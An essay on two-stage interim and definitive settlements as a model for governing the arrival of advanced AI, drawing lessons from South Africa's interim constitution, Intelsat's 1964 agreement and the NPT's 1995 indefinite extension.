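# Staged settlement proposals for governing a transition to advanced AI

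## What a two-stage settlement is

In a two-stage settlement, provisional terms, called the interim arrangement, apply until a planned later decision confirms or replaces them. The terms adopted in that second stage, which are meant to last, are called the definitive arrangement. Countries coming out of war or dictatorship have often governed themselves under an interim constitution while they wrote a permanent one. Some writers on artificial intelligence now propose handling the arrival of very capable AI in a similar way, by agreeing on workable terms for the next few years and leaving the final division of power and resources to a later decision.

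Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. An intelligence explosion would be a period in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities rise much faster than before, so superintelligence might quickly follow AGI. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to build an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Lock-in means that an institution or set of values becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time.

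MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, point out that whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows, and that the obvious answer is the project's governing board. If a large intelligence explosion then gives the project an overwhelming lead, the board's internal rules start to work as a constitution for the world. How likely this is depends on how fast, long and concentrated the explosion is, which nobody knows yet. MacAskill and Hadshar want such a project to run under an explicitly interim, time-bound arrangement, because designing a good world government is very hard and people should be able to do it better after more thought and with AGI's help. They present the note as work in progress, and claim only that this scenario makes interim terms more desirable than they would otherwise be, not that such terms are best all things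 considered.

The AI proposals fall into three families. The first is an interim international project, which would put AGI development under a group of governments. The project's founding terms would come up for renegotiation after some years, as those of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. The second is a temporary limit that would halt or slow development, for example through a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation used to train an AI system. The third is a delay of irreversible decisions while humanity works out what is valuable, an idea that philosophers call the long reflection.

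### Why negotiators split a settlement in two

*Interim Constitutions* (Zulueta-Fülscher, 2015), a study for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, observes that political circumstances usually dictate the use of a two-stage settlement. Sometimes the parties cannot resolve a fundamental disagreement in the time they have. Sometimes they lack information, most often about who will hold power after the next election. They also usually need rules at once, because somebody has to govern while they negotiate. *Interim Constitutions in Post-Conflict Settings, Discussion Report* (Bell, Bisarya and colleagues, 2014) describes this need to govern during negotiations as a tension between fluidity and order, which an interim constitution is one way of resolving.

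Zulueta-Fülscher defines an interim constitution as a founding legal text that claims supremacy for a certain period, pending a final constitution that its makers already envisage. She adds that no constitution is ever really final. "Final" means that the drafters expect no successor, and "definitive" means the same for an arrangement in any field.

The record of interim constitutions is mixed. Zulueta-Fülscher counted 30 adopted between 1990 and 2015. Eighteen led to a final constitution, many of them within a year or two. Nine were still in force when she wrote, including Eritrea's from 1992. The other three were replaced by a second interim text. Her count excludes Hungary, where the interim constitution of 1989 became permanent after an attempt at second-stage drafting failed. Most of the countries that adopted an interim constitution during or after a conflict relapsed into fighting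 or never stopped, though any settlement would have struggled there.

### South Africa, 1993 to 1997

South Africa is the standard example of a two-stage settlement that reached its second stage. Formal moves towards negotiation between the white minority government and the liberation movements began in February 1990, and the talks nearly collapsed over who should write the new constitution. The Constitutional Court described the deadlock in its judgment of 6 September 1996. The liberation movements held that only an elected body could write a constitution, because none of the negotiators had won a free election with universal suffrage. The government and other minority groups were prepared to give up power, but they wanted to help shape the framework first because they feared what an elected majority might do if it could write the constitution without limits.

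The compromise was to adopt an interim constitution first and a final one later. The negotiators agreed on the interim constitution in November 1993, and it took effect on 27 April 1994. Published by the South African government as *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, Act 200 of 1993* (1993), it provided for a coalition government in which any party with at least 20 seats in the National Assembly could join the cabinet and claim posts in proportion to its seats. Meanwhile, the two houses of the new parliament would sit together as the Constitutional Assembly, which had two years from the National Assembly's first sitting to pass a final constitution by two-thirds of all its members. Clauses on the provinces also needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

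A schedule of 34 Constitutional Principles, which the negotiators fixed before anyone voted, protected the minority. Some were broad, such as a single sovereign state with a democratic government. Others were specific, including special majorities for constitutional amendments, a place for minority parties in the legislative process, and provincial powers not substantially weaker than those in the interim constitution. The final text would have no force until a new Constitutional Court had certified that all of it complied with the principles. The assembly could change many of its own procedural rules by a two-thirds vote, but not the principles or the requirement of certification. One-fifth of its members could also send a draft to the court for an opinion, so a small party could find out whether its objection was sound before the process ended.

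The negotiators planned for failure as well:

1. A draft with a majority but not two-thirds would go to a panel of five constitutional experts, who had 30 days to recommend amendments unanimously.
2. If that did not produce two-thirds, a simple majority could approve a text. Once the court had certified it, the text would go to a referendum and need 60 per cent of the votes cast.
3. If the voters rejected it, or the two years ran out with no text, the President had to dissolve Parliament. A newly elected assembly would then have one year, and would need only 60 per cent of its members.

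A minority large enough to block a two-thirds vote could therefore cause delay, but it would hand the decision to voters, and its members would risk losing their seats.

Nobody had to use these steps, but the assembly rewrote them shortly before the deadline. The Government Gazette's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Third Amendment Act, 1996* (1996), which the President signed in April, removed the rule that missing the deadline would by itself dissolve Parliament. A majority draft that missed the date would go to the expert panel instead. The 1993 chapter also had no procedure for a text the court refused, so the assembly gave itself three months to correct a refused draft, and one month after any further refusal. The South African deadline was therefore firm, but the people bound by it could and did soften the penalty for missing it.

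With a week to go, the parties had still not agreed on property, education or labour, according to the Constitutional Court Trust's *Background to the Constitutional Assembly*. Trade unions held a national strike on 30 April. The parties settled education on the night of 7 May, and the next day the assembly adopted the text with about 86 per cent of its members in favour.

The court refused it anyway. The judges had heard nine days of argument in July and received objections from five political parties and 84 private parties. Their September judgment listed the text's failures. It did not protect the right of individual employers to bargain collectively, and it shielded certain ordinary statutes from constitutional review. It did not require a special enough procedure for amendments or sufficiently entrench the bill of rights. It did not adequately safeguard the independence of several watchdog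 bodies, its chapter on local government lacked detail, and it gave the provinces substantially less power than before. The judges called that last point the hardest question in the case and admitted that their assessment was partly subjective. They thought none of the defects should be a serious obstacle to a corrected text.

South Africa's Constitutional Assembly passed an amended text on 11 October 1996, five weeks after the Constitutional Court refused to certify the first one, according to ConstitutionNet's *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution*. The court heard the second case from 18 to 20 November and certified the text on 4 December, according to its judgment, *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996). The final constitution replaced the interim one in 1997.

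The judges compared the new text with the principles and generally did not compare it with the interim constitution. Negotiators without a mandate had compiled that document, they wrote, and it had "no claim to lasting legitimacy or exemplary status". The assembly could keep, change or drop any of it within the limits of the principles. Provincial power was the exception, because the principles made the interim terms a minimum for the final ones. The assembly's text gave the provinces less power than that minimum.

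### Five features of a working settlement

Five features of the design visibly helped South Africa's settlement succeed, though one success cannot show which parts were necessary. Cases from other countries show what happens when one of the five is weak or missing.

The assembly's two-year deadline was tight but achievable, and the people responsible would face consequences if they missed it. By contrast, Nepal's interim constitution of 2007 lasted until 2015, through two constituent assemblies that could not agree on how many provinces a federal Nepal should have or where their borders should run.

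*The Impact of Guiding Principles on Constitution Making* (Zulueta-Fülscher and Noël, 2025) found that principles the parties had fixed in advance guided 19 of the 49 processes that produced new final constitutions between 2000 and 2023. When parties negotiate detailed principles, the draft constitution usually reflects them. In The Gambia, however, every party accepted the principle of presidential term limits, but nobody specified whether terms already served would count, and a later draft constitution failed in parliament over that question.

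There was an agreed constituency, meaning that everyone who mattered accepted who was entitled to a say in the second stage. In South Africa this was the whole adult population, voting in one election. A two-thirds requirement is meaningless until people agree on who is being counted, and the negotiators had settled that by the time they wrote the rules. In Mali in 2021, by contrast, opposition groups boycotted the national dialogue that set the principles, and the constitution that followed greatly strengthened the president.

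A neutral arbiter judged the result, which is the rarest of the five. Zulueta-Fülscher and Noël found a formal certification mechanism in only four of their 19 cases. Burundi's government withdrew its draft from the court and went straight to a referendum, and Fiji's military rulers never set up the tribunal they had decreed. Kosovo and Montenegro relied on international bodies. In 2023 Chile set up a weaker device, a committee split evenly between appointees of the left and right, but never used it because any ruling would have needed votes from both camps. Zulueta-Fülscher and Noël conclude that such mechanisms constrain a majority only if they do not depend on its consent. South Africa's court was able to refuse a text that 86 per cent of the assembly supported, and the assembly then revised it.

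Finally, the interim terms could still be changed when the second stage came. This depends partly on law. Under the South African rules, nearly everything in the interim constitution was clearly open to change. It also depends on power. Whoever governs under the interim terms must be unable to keep them by force or by stalling, or must have some reason to want the second stage. Zulueta-Fülscher found interim provisions "sticky", more likely than not to survive into the permanent framework, even in states where nobody had anything like a superintelligence.

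### The rival: settling the rules now

The strongest alternative is to agree on the substantive rules at once, without relying on a second stage. The 1995 peace agreement that ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina did this by including a final constitution. For AI, the argument is that the parties may never again be as evenly matched as they are before an intelligence explosion. Until then, no government knows whether it will come out ahead, so each has a reason to accept limits that protect the losers. Afterwards, the winner may not need anyone's agreement. Zulueta-Fülscher and Noël report that, similarly, uncertainty about their future representation may be the most important reason constitution-makers settle details early. Second stages also fail fairly often. Zulueta-Fülscher (2023) notes in *How Constitution-making Fails and What We Can Learn from It* that failure can be temporary,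 but that conflict may recur while a country waits.

Forethought, which published MacAskill and Hadshar's note, also published a proposal close to this view in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). The United States would pause frontier development for one month when AI crossed defined capability thresholds, and would convene other nations to draft treaties on the problems that an intelligence explosion would raise. The pause is technically an interim arrangement, but it is very short, and all the substance would be in the treaties. Forethought's summary leaves open whether enforcement and the technical details would work. A month is also very little time compared with the two years South Africa had, which were barely enough for one country that had already agreed on a list of principles.

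The main objection to settling now, which led MacAskill and Hadshar to interim terms, is that people would be writing lasting rules for a world they do not yet understand, and could lock in a mistake as easily as a good rule. Specifying details early can also lose political support by alienating groups that took no part in the negotiations.

In practice, the two approaches differ by degree. South Africa settled 34 principles at the start and left the rest open, while Burundi's principles of 2000 were so detailed that they were almost a constitution. An AI agreement could fall anywhere in that range. Where it should fall depends mostly on how far the weaker parties can trust that the second stage will happen and that they will still have influence when it does. The less they can trust this, the more of their essential interests the first stage has to protect.

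## How Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964 was replaced

Intelsat, the international organisation that built and ran the first global system of communications satellites, began in 1964 under an interim arrangement that favoured the United States in almost every respect. An American company held most of the votes and managed the satellites, so weaker members had to decide how far they could trust a second stage. The interim arrangement lasted eight and a half years. The members then adopted a definitive one that capped the American vote and phased the company out as manager.

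### The company and the negotiations

In the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, the US Congress made it national policy to set up a commercial satellite system in cooperation with other countries, before the United States had consulted any of them. American officials wanted a quick success in the space race with the Soviet Union, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private network that would leave out poorer countries.

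Congress gave the job to a new profit-making company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). Its shareholders elected twelve of the fifteen directors and the President appointed the other three. Although the company was private, the President supervised its dealings with foreign governments.

American officials planned for two stages from the start. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for a February 1964 meeting with European governments in Rome, proposed one set of terms for the first years and, later, a definitive structure that would accommodate more countries' interests. The officials admitted that they had not got far in thinking about the later structure. Their immediate aim was to bring other countries in without delaying COMSAT's schedule.

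COMSAT wanted to bargain with each country separately, but the Europeans insisted on negotiating together. Forethought reports that they considered threatening to build a rival system but dropped the idea because they lacked the technology. The United States brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the European bloc. It kept the talks away from the United Nations, where it expected developing countries to demand one vote per country.

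The Soviet Union came late to the discussion, partly by American design. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, recommended meeting Soviet officials in June 1964, when the European talks would be far enough along that Soviet participation would carry little risk. According to State Department records, the Soviet delegates complained at that meeting that any country joining after the first six months would have to accept whatever terms the existing members set. The Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 launched its own organisation, Intersputnik, which remained small.

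### Votes under the interim arrangement

The interim agreement opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964 and came into force the same day. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains its full text and that of a companion contract, the Special Agreement. Each member, or the telecommunications body it nominated, had a quota, a percentage that set its share of the costs, its share of the satellites and its votes on the governing committee. The negotiators estimated the costs at $200 million. COMSAT held the American quota and was also the manager. It oversaw the design, construction and operation of the satellites under the committee's general policies, and it normally chose the outside companies that developed and supplied the equipment.

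Forethought gives the American quota as 60.1 per cent, but the annex to the Special Agreement lists 61.0, and the annex's nineteen quotas add up to 100 only with that figure. The small difference matters because the negotiators reserved up to 17 per cent for countries that joined later, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion to make room. A quota of 61.0 would fall to 50.6 at the lowest, whereas 60.1 would fall to 49.9. Ordinary decisions needed only a simple majority, so the other members could in principle have outvoted the United States if it held 49.9 per cent, but not if it held 50.6. Forethought's minimum of 50.5 per cent is nearly right but does not follow from its starting figure, so 60.1 is probably 61.0 with two digits swapped.

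| Share of votes (per cent) | August 1964 | With the 17 per cent reserve full |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European members | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Later members | 0 | 17.0 |

The committee had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, COMSAT could carry an ordinary vote alone, but a quorum required other members with another 8.5 points.

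Fourteen kinds of decision had a higher threshold. They included the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, the charges for using the system and COMSAT's own fee as manager. For these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points, so the United States needed that many from its partners. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree, and the Europeans could block these decisions if they voted together.

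The United States did not want the Europeans to be able to hold up the first satellites indefinitely. If the committee had not agreed within 60 days on the type of satellite, a budget item, a contract or a launch, the number of extra votes needed fell from 12.5 to 8.5, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan could supply. The lower threshold applied only to decisions needed for the first satellites, due in 1965, and for basic global coverage, due in late 1967. The Europeans could delay the initial network by two months at a time but not stop it. They could still block decisions on COMSAT's fee, the charges and later generations of satellites.

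The balance would also shift as countries joined. Once new members had filled the reserve, Canada, Australia and Japan would together have had 7.1 points, too few to meet even the lower threshold. But the United States could then have sought the new members' votes, and a united Europe could no longer have blocked a major decision that everyone else supported. According to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, so the rules mattered mostly because each side knew what would happen if it refused to compromise.

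### What the founders promised about the second stage

The interim agreement included a timetable for replacing it. The committee had to recommend definitive arrangements within a year of the first global system starting operation, and no later than 1 January 1969. Its report had to represent "all shades of opinion". The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the members committed to seeking definitive arrangements that would take effect by 1 January 1970.

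They also made four promises that would hold whatever form the second stage took:

1. Its aims would fit the principles in the interim agreement's preamble, which included a single global system open to all states.
2. Every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN body that coordinates radio and telephone services, could join.
3. The new terms would safeguard what existing members had invested.
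4. Every member would have an opportunity to help determine general policy.

These covered much less than South Africa's 34 principles. They did not address how many votes the United States would have or whether COMSAT would stay on as manager, the questions the Europeans cared about most. The founders even told the committee to consider keeping the interim arrangements permanently.

The 1970 date was a target with no penalty for missing it. Under the last article of the agreement, the interim terms stayed in force until definitive ones replaced them, so a deadlock would have left COMSAT in charge with most of the votes. Intelsat's founders had therefore arranged for delay to benefit the strongest member, unlike South Africa's negotiators, who arranged for it to disadvantage the people responsible.

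### The conferences of 1969 to 1971

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached all the inhabited continents in 1969, about two years later than planned. Abbott Washburn recalled in an interview for COMSAT History that the organisation had by then grown from eleven countries to about 69. Many of the newcomers were small, and according to a US government paper, the committee had been admitting small countries since early 1966 with a quota of 0.05 per cent each, however little they expected to use the system.

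The committee delivered its report in December 1968, just before the deadline, and the first conference ran from 24 February to 21 March 1969. The conference did not get far beyond procedure, so a preparatory committee met three times that year to narrow the proposals. The breakthrough came at a second conference in February and March 1970, when Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. A working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft. The third conference opened on 14 April 1971, and amending the unresolved parts of the draft required a two-thirds majority. Delegates agreed the text in May, more than a year after the target date.

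American lawyers had already considered how to handle a member that refused the new terms. English (1969), in *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II*, circulated a draft concluding that the definitive arrangements could take effect without every existing member, so long as those left out received a fair financial settlement. The delegates adopted a similar rule. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) would take effect 60 days after two-thirds of the interim members had joined it, provided that they held at least two-thirds of the quotas. No small country could hold up the second stage under this rule, but the United States could, because the other members together held less than two-thirds of the quotas.

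The delegates also required the agreement to come into force within eighteen months of opening for signature on 20 August 1971, or not at all. Members reached the two-thirds mark only in December 1972, and the agreement took effect in February 1973, less than three weeks before the limit expired. If a few governments had taken another month, the interim terms would have stayed in force, with no new date for replacing them.

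### What the definitive arrangement changed

No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the new board of governors, however much it used the satellites. Any excess was divided equally among the other governors. A substantive decision could pass with the support of at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes. Even with the full 40 per cent, the United States needed nearly 27 more percentage points from others, more than twice what the interim rules had required for major decisions. Alternatively, all but three of the governors could pass a measure regardless of their combined votes, so the United States lost its absolute veto and needed three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a measure.

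A new Assembly of Parties gave each member state one vote. Its powers over general policy were mostly advisory, but it decided on amendments and confirmed the chief executive's appointment. The Assembly partly fulfilled the promise that every member would help determine policy.

COMSAT lost its management role gradually. It stayed on under contract for six years, to early 1979, while Intelsat built up its own executive staff. The definitive arrangement thus contained a smaller interim one, and the delegates set much stricter terms for it than the founders had set in 1964, including a fixed end. The board had to begin a study of permanent management within one year and report within four, and the assembly had to choose a structure within five. A director general had to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT for the rest of its contract.

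The third large change allowed members to set up separate international satellite systems. The United States had wanted to keep Intelsat as the single commercial network, and the delegates kept that aim in the preamble. But a member now only had to consult the assembly, which would consider whether the new satellites were technically compatible with Intelsat's and whether they would cause it "significant economic harm". The assembly had six months to respond and could only make recommendations. Members planning domestic systems had to consult the board on technical compatibility alone, and military systems were exempt.

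The United States could also discourage rivals by controlling launches. A memorandum written before the 1969 conference, held by the National Archives, pointed out that no country could set up a regional system without launch services, so this control could protect Intelsat. The memorandum opposed promising a launch to anyone before the conference, even to Canada for a domestic system, unless the promise protected American interests in Intelsat. During the negotiations, launch policy became entangled with the assembly's voting rule. American delegates held that a proposed system received an adverse finding if it failed to win two-thirds of the assembly. Others thought that an adverse finding itself needed two-thirds. A State Department letter explained that the difference mattered because the United States had already given European ministers preliminary assurances about what it would do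 after an adverse finding.

The definitive arrangement lasted 28 years, until Intelsat was privatised in 2001. Domestic satellite systems began competing with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s.

### Why the United States accepted it

Everyone expected the American lead in communications satellites to shrink. In 1964 only the United States had launched any, and State Department officials thought it would be at least several years before a European country could do so with its own rockets. They wrote that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years" and predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the later structure in return for letting COMSAT manage the first one. Forethought describes the promise of a second stage as largely a concession to Europe, and reports that the American negotiators tried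 to make the interim period as long as they could.

The exchange suited the United States because it cared most about decisions that had to be made early, above all the choice of satellite. AT&T had worked on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator and works with simpler stations, which made it better suited to poorer countries. Forethought argues that early control let the United States secure the geostationary system it wanted. The 1964 documents support this less clearly, since COMSAT was not due to choose between the two systems until September 1965 and the Defense Department had been planning its own medium-altitude network. By 1964, American officials had clearly decided that they wanted to make the choice themselves.

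The United States expected its position to weaken, which helps explain why it agreed to a second stage in 1964 but is a poorer explanation of why it went through with one. A country in decline has good reason to keep the terms it won when it was stronger. In 1971 the United States still held more than half the quotas, and it could have let the talks drag on.

Stalling would have had drawbacks, however. Any member could leave on three months' notice. The network needed ground stations on foreign soil and radio frequencies, which countries allocated through an international body where each had one vote. The United States had also created Intelsat partly to win friends among governments that would have resented being kept on interim terms. Most importantly, Europeans who were unhappy with Intelsat could build their own network once they had rockets, so the United States could probably get a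 better deal before then. This is an inference from the declining American lead. Officials did not spell it out in the 1964 papers, but it fits the timing. The American concessions in 1973 were also tolerable, because the United States kept up to 40 per cent of the votes, a six-year contract for COMSAT and the headquarters in Washington.

### How much one success can show

Intelsat reached its second stage without two of the features that helped South Africa. Its deadline had no force, and no neutral arbiter compared the definitive text with the four promises. The members did sign an *Agreement on Arbitration*, which took effect in November 1966 according to UK Parliament, but it covered legal disputes under the Special Agreement, not the content of the definitive terms. Intelsat shows that a two-stage settlement can work without these protections if the strongest party has its own reasons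 to proceed. A single case can't show how often that happens, especially as Forethought chose to study Intelsat because it had achieved its aims.

The circumstances also favoured replacing the agreement. The founders were mostly American allies, and the armed forces could build separate systems for their most sensitive traffic. Running a telephone network did not help COMSAT resist being replaced. Forethought, which proposes an AGI project modelled on Intelsat, acknowledges that AGI would matter far more to the military. It also notes that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, since it relies on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. This gives those allies more bargaining power than the Europeans had in 1964, at least until the United States can make the chips itself or has enough of them.

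The largest difference between Intelsat and AI is that the United States expected its influence over Intelsat to decline anyway, so it traded later influence for early control. Forethought concedes that a country whose dominance was growing might be less willing to make the same trade. If AI speeds up its own development, the leading country could expect to be much stronger by the second stage than when it signed the first, and it would then be giving up a position that was still improving.

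## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term became indefinite

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a better guide than Intelsat to what a rising power does when provisional terms come up for decision, because the United States became much stronger relative to other countries during the treaty's initial term. Governments signed the treaty in 1968, and it came into force in 1970 for 25 years. In 1995, after the collapse of the Soviet Union, its members extended it indefinitely on the same terms.

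### An unequal bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. Every other member promises not to acquire them and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that it is not diverting civil nuclear material to weapons.

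In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to civil nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or target. A nuclear power can therefore keep its weapons for decades and still claim to be complying, whereas a country that builds its first bomb has plainly broken the treaty, and inspectors may catch it.

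The other members could not tighten these terms against the wishes of the five, because an amendment needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state. But Article X.2 gave them one decision that the five could not veto. After 25 years, a conference would decide by a simple majority of members whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The conference could not change the treaty's other terms or choose to end it.

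The article also left out what would happen if no option won a majority. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025) point out in *A subtle call to greatness* that a "hung conference" could have put the treaty's future in doubt, and that this possibility gave the non-nuclear states some bargaining power. Intelsat's founders had avoided that kind of uncertainty by keeping the interim terms in force until new ones replaced them.

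### Why European governments wanted a time limit

Neither superpower wanted the treaty to have a fixed term. According to Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, the American draft of 1965 and the Soviet draft of 1967 both had it last indefinitely, and the objections came largely from Western Europe. West Germany feared that its industry would fall behind in modern technology, and preferred a term of five to ten years. Switzerland argued that nobody could make a permanent commitment in a field changing so fast, and that non-nuclear states could not bind themselves forever if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own weapons.

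Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with any country free to leave at renewal on six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected this because it made leaving too easy. The superpowers' final draft set a single 25-year term, perhaps because the nuclear age was then about 25 years old.

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, uses the NPT to test a general theory of why countries sign agreements that expire. She argues that they do so because they do not yet know how an agreement will divide the gains between them. Suppose two countries expect to share the benefits equally, but one will in fact get 70 per cent, and neither knows which. Under an agreement lasting two periods, the unlucky country gets 30 per cent both times. If they renegotiate after one period, they can restore equal shares for the second. Renegotiation is a burden, but cautious countries will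 accept it if they are uncertain enough. Renegotiation is less worthwhile when outcomes also fluctuate for unrelated reasons, because neither country can then tell which results came from the agreement.

By 1995 the Europeans had learned that the treaty did not prevent European integration, and the United States had given them military help and a nuclear guarantee. Onderco finds that by then they had dropped their opposition to an indefinite term.

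The model is less useful for explaining the conference itself. It lets the parties renegotiate as they learn more but leaves out changes in their bargaining power, according to the notes on the article in Monotonous Menagerie's *Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011). By 1995 bargaining power had changed a great deal. Opposition to an indefinite term now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, which complained that the nuclear powers had not disarmed. During the Cold War, such countries could play one superpower off against the other, but now only one superpower remained.

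### The conference of April and May 1995

The conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May, and 175 of the treaty's 178 members attended, according to the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995). Any option needed a majority of all members, or 90 votes.

Onderco lists critics' three main alternatives to an indefinite term. One was a series of fixed periods, each requiring a new vote (a "green light"). Another was a series that would continue unless the members voted to stop it (a "red light"). The third was an extension that depended on progress towards disarmament.

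The United States took the conference far more seriously than earlier ones. Craig and colleagues count 58 people in its delegation, under Vice President Al Gore, compared with 25 at the 1985 review conference. They describe the American campaign as arm-twisting combined with divide-and-rule. The nuclear powers also made some concessions. The Acronym Institute records that in the weeks and months before the conference, they gave up the idea of an easy exit from a future test ban after ten years. Each also made a declaration about not using nuclear weapons against countries without them.

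Three proposals were submitted by the 5 May deadline, according to the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). Mexico submitted one alone. Canada's proposal, for an indefinite extension, eventually had 111 sponsors, while a rival proposal from Indonesia and its partners had 14. Malaysia, which supported the rival proposal, explained that this plan would have renewed the treaty for 25 years at a time. The Canadian proposal had a comfortable majority before any vote.

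Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided, did not want a vote. He negotiated privately with representatives of the main political groups and produced a package of three decisions, which he put to the conference on 11 May. The first strengthened the treaty's five-yearly reviews, mainly by adding preparatory meetings. The second set out principles and objectives, including a treaty to ban nuclear tests, another to ban the production of fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. The third extended the treaty indefinitely. Dhanapala observed that a majority clearly existed, asked whether anyone objected, and declared all three adopted.

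Minutes later the conference adopted a resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, which Arab states had demanded because Israel had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty. Russia, Britain and the United States sponsored it.

Craig and colleagues call the extension a decision by consensus, but several delegations objected as soon as it passed. Syria would not agree to any extension until Israel joined the treaty. Malaysia denied that there was a consensus and claimed that a secret ballot would have gone the other way. That seems unlikely, since at least 22 of the 111 sponsors of Canada's proposal would have had to abandon it, even if nobody else voted for it. The text of the decision, by the NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995), bases the extension on the fact that "a majority exists" rather than on consensus.

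### What the non-nuclear states gave up

Craig and colleagues argue that the non-nuclear states gave up their only leverage over the nuclear powers for very little. The new principles were not legally binding, and the longer reviews had no authority to require disarmament. The Acronym Institute calls the package "politically binding", meaning that a government would damage its reputation by ignoring it. Malaysia and its allies had sought commitments to a test ban and the elimination of nuclear weapons by set dates, but the nuclear powers had refused.

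"Only leverage" is a slight overstatement. Any member can still refuse to endorse a review conference's final document, and any can leave the treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. But neither is a collective decision that could go against the nuclear powers.

That leverage would also have been hard for the non-nuclear states to use, because the treaty protects them from each other as well as favouring the five nuclear powers. A country that helped to end the NPT in protest at American weapons might have found its neighbour building a bomb, while the United States would have kept its arsenal. The non-nuclear states' main loss in 1995 was the chance to renew the treaty for a limited period, which was a much safer form of pressure. The treaty would have survived, and the nuclear powers would have needed another majority to extend it again, in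 2020 if the renewal had been for 25 years.

Members could still leave the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but this has not led North Korea to disarm. An indefinite term removes the date on which all members reconsider a treaty together, but it does little to stop a single member from leaving if that member is determined and can bear the consequences.

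### Disarmament and the reviews since 1995

The nuclear powers kept part of the first promise. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, a year after the extension, but thirty years later it is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. The 1995 principles also included the goal of a treaty banning the production of fissile material, but in 2026 members were still asking the nuclear powers to stop producing it.

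Nuclear arsenals have shrunk since the 1995 conference, where Malaysia's delegate said the five nuclear-weapon states had more than 41,000 warheads, slightly more than in 1970. By January 2025 all nine nuclear-armed countries together had 12,241, according to a Stockholm research institute's estimate reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The comparison is rough, but it implies a fall of about 70 per cent, almost all of it in the American and Russian arsenals. It is hard to credit the extension package with this, because the two countries had already signed their first treaty on strategic reductions in 1991, as the Cold War was ending. The last such treaty, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

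Members agreed on further disarmament commitments at the 2000 and 2010 review conferences, but have not adopted a final document since. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and that Russia objected in 2022 to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

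The 2026 conference ended on 22 May, also without agreement. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran in February, and the American delegation insisted that the draft include a sentence ruling out an Iranian bomb. Iran refused and wanted the draft to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward.

Even if he had, it would have contained little about disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, who were quarrelling about almost everything else, worked together to remove specific commitments from successive drafts. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the conference's failure on their reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus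 Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft included the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The final draft omitted it. China had insisted on much the same principle immediately after the treaty was extended without a vote in 1995, when Malaysia was warning that the nuclear powers now had a "carte blanche".

These failures do not prove that the extension was a mistake. Non-nuclear states dissatisfied with disarmament had also blocked agreement in 1980 and 1990, before the renewal decision. The disputes that prevented agreement at the last three conferences were mostly about particular regions, though the 2015 dispute concerned a promise that had helped secure the extension.

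### Whether permanence was worth the price

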